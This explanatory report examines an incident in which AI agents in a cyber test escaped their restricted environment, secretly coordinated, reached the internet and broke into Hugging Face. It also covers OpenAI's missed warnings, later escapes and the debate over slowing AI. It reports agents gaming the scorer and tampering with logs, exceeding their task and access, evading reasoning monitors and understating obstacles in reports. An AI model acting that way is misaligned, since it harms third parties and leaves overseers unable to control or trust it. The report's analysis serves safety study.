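These are the main dates in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent tries and fails to get out of its restricted environment. Others start leaving each other messages. |
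| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of a shared internal service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes its cyber tests. |
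| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face, stops the test and tells the public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and others from the same family. |

The first escape attempt came 64 days before the break-in began, and people at OpenAI saw agents misusing the internet more than six weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July, staff closed the routes the agents had used and resumed testing two days after taking the service offline, but the agents found another way out within about a day. The leaders responsible for incident response had fixed the software fault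 that the agents exploited, but they hadn't yet grasped that the agents were sending each other messages, or why that mattered.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise the break-in itself. It connected the incident to its own agents nine days after the break-in started, and by then Hugging Face had already announced it.

### What kind of warning it was

OpenAI itself calls the agents' behaviour misaligned. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the outside investigation, reports in a short summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheating method that worked on every task. They then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

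The test had encouraged this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common while it was training the models, because training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Aschenbrenner described this problem in *Superalignment*: training can penalise only the misbehaviour that somebody notices.

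None of this shows that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, such as gaining power. One of the investigators discussed their motives in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished. A commenter there suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish the task, and used secrecy and teamwork because they helped. If so, the incident is better evidence about models that cheat under pressure than about a model that behaves well until it can take over. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But companies run their newest and most capable models in research settings first, often without those protections.

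The incident was also unusually easy to study because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That margin is short, but it suggests that an existing technique, used more widely, could have given enough warning.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside investigation, in which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the break-in but not the missed signs of May and June, so the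 public account of those signs comes mainly from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation of such an incident, including which training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

Whether the warning came early enough depends on how soon a similar failure could be catastrophic. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The break-in would then have come 8 to 14 months before a failure that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei gave no calculation, and people could still recover from damage on that scale. But if he is roughly right, there is much less time than the three years that investigation,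 research and adoption took in the earlier invented example. OpenAI's first technical report came 37 days after the discovery, so investigation can be faster than in that example, but finding and spreading a remedy for the misalignment itself may not be.

### Two pauses and a second escape

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in, along with models derived from it. It began restricting internet access throughout its research systems, isolating risky code more strictly and monitoring models' reasoning during training and tests. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, whereas the people on call on 27 June chose to let the test run.

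OpenAI also warned in its August report that agents could find and exploit a single configuration mistake in an otherwise secure system. On 20 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* counts this as the company's second pause in three months. It adds that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

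OpenAI spent part of its 11-day training pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and that some found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired the faults the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an "offline world".

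The pause was therefore useful, though short. OpenAI attacked its own systems before another model did, and found serious weaknesses that remained two months after the break-in. The September escape also seems to have been much less serious than July's. OpenAI described the access as limited and said it had contained the incident. This is what people would expect if a company were learning from its mistakes.

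Outsiders can be less sure that the repairs are complete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

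By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number partly reflects how hard OpenAI was looking, because it comes from a review of what the agents had done both before and since July. Better monitoring can increase the number of reported incidents even when incidents aren't becoming more common. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

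Most of the changes that OpenAI made before it resumed training were containment measures, which make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage but don't change the model's goals. OpenAI also plans to change how it trains models, for instance by teaching safe behaviour earlier in training and by setting thresholds at which staff must step in. It says many of the methods were in development well before the break-in. The company could respond within weeks partly because researchers had started months or years earlier, which is a reason to value time before a warning as well as after it.

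### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

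This was a better response to a warning than the one that followed the alerts in June. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, before the model harmed anyone, and gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic. The first fault also resembles what went wrong in July, when agents went far beyond their assigned task.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

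One of the two problems OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 was how honestly the model reported. GPT-6.1's replacement did worse on this measure than GPT-6, the model already on sale, so seven weeks were not enough to get back to GPT-6's standard. The replacement may still have been better than GPT-6.1, since the quoted results compare it only with GPT-6.

OpenAI had more success with a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released in October. The model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of a task and to be honest about its limitations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). These are OpenAI's own results, but they show that the faults don't have to get worse with every release.

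thezvi thinks that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to become harder as models improve. One could also see steady scores in a more capable model as a modest success. But equal scores are harder to trust when the newer model is better at recognising tests.

The weaker monitoring could make future warnings easier to miss. In July, investigators could reconstruct what the agents were doing because the agents had written it down. If a later model attempts something similar but its reasoning reveals less, people may notice only the damage, or nothing. The investigator who wrote on Planned Obsolescence called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. There have been more incidents since July, which counts against the most literal reading of this prediction, but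 they were small escapes rather than another failure big enough to alarm people outside the industry.

OpenAI also had some rules ready before it needed them. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Terra reached the same level. By 27 October, OpenAI was selling Terra, with the protections built for Astra, to developers and to all paying ChatGPT subscribers covered by the launch, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Preparing in advance therefore let OpenAI reuse its safeguards, but people had only about eight weeks to study the first Critical model before such models became cheap and widely available.

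### The request for an extra year or two

Employees concerned about the speed of AI development wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier," and Amodei's September essay took up the same theme. He proposed that companies make AI more capable at a slower rate, without stopping training altogether. He was worried about the Hugging Face incident, AI's role in building its successors, and the drastically faster progress since roughly that summer.

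Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time for alignment.

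He would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, align models with human values, work out what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The July incident shows why running companies more carefully could help quickly. More careful staff could have stopped the test on 27 June without any new theory of alignment. A year might also be long enough to trace the agents' cheating to particular training runs, change the training and check that the change lasts in the next model.

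His argument is consistent with the view that only the last years before superintelligence count, but because he thinks those years have begun, it also supports a version of the claim that short timelines raise the risk. If he is right, each year of delay from now on should lower the risk, even if a delay in 2015 would have done little good.

Eli Lifland, who estimated in 2022 that the risk would be only slightly lower if advanced AI arrived later, now thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. In December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems speeding up safety research. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He and Dario Amodei disagree mainly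 about how much work is left. They agree that more time would help, though each has a stake in the question, since Amodei leads a company that wants to keep building and Lifland campaigns for a longer slowdown.

Amodei asked AI companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He also asked democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the pace of progress, then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Donald Trump refused to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

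The first step has gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his follow-up essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, and that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If OpenAI had had embedded evaluators in May, someone with no stake in the next release might have pressed the company to investigate the first messages between agents. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, which is when the arrangement matters most.

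The other steps take longer. Four and a half months after the break-in, Amodei offered "an early outline" of a law. Its five principles include auditing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The longest pause with a reported start and end, OpenAI's in September, lasted 11 days, about 3% of the shorter delay Amodei had asked for. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

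In another critical reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Amodei has to believe that well-run companies and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that this will remain true. The record of 2026 fits his view. Ordinary carelessness explains much of what happened in July, and more care would have prevented a good deal of harm. But the record gives no evidence that such care would be enough for a system that could defeat its developers.

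### Without a slower 2026

The cases weaken the strongest version of the claim, that fast progress leaves no warnings. People saw agents cheat, cooperate secretly and escape while it was still possible to shut them down. People also stopped training within days of discovering the break-in, published long reports within weeks and cancelled a release that had failed internal tests. The three investigators and the leaders of several competing companies took the danger seriously.

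The recurrences support a milder version, in which warnings come but leave too little time to learn from them. Another model got out just after OpenAI published its lessons from July. OpenAI paused, fixed the problems it found and resumed, but the next flagship model was no better aligned on most tests. This evidence is stronger for alignment than for security, because OpenAI has shown that it can find and close many security holes in 11 days, but not that it can correct a model's goals that quickly.

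However, the failures might have had little to do with speed. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June didn't need another year to make a better decision. If AI progress had been slower, they might still have dismissed the same alert, and the company might have put off repairs because nothing seemed urgent. But if its rivals had been less close, the company might not have resumed testing after two days. Nobody can test how the same people would have acted if progress had been half as fast.

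One recurrence is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that fast progress makes companies much worse at learning from warnings and that it makes no difference. They put the probability of a second escape within three months at 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. After the September escape, they should raise their confidence in the first case from 50% to 60%. Further incidents at OpenAI would raise it less, because all the incidents share the same staff, training methods and computer systems.

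The cases also include only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed. The record of 2026 would not include a model that had learned to behave well until it could take control, or incidents that a company kept quiet. The time between these warnings and superintelligence is still unknown. Developers will have had about two years to learn from the Hugging Face break-in if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but about fourteen if it arrives in 2040, in which case the slow start in the summer of 2026 will have mattered much less.
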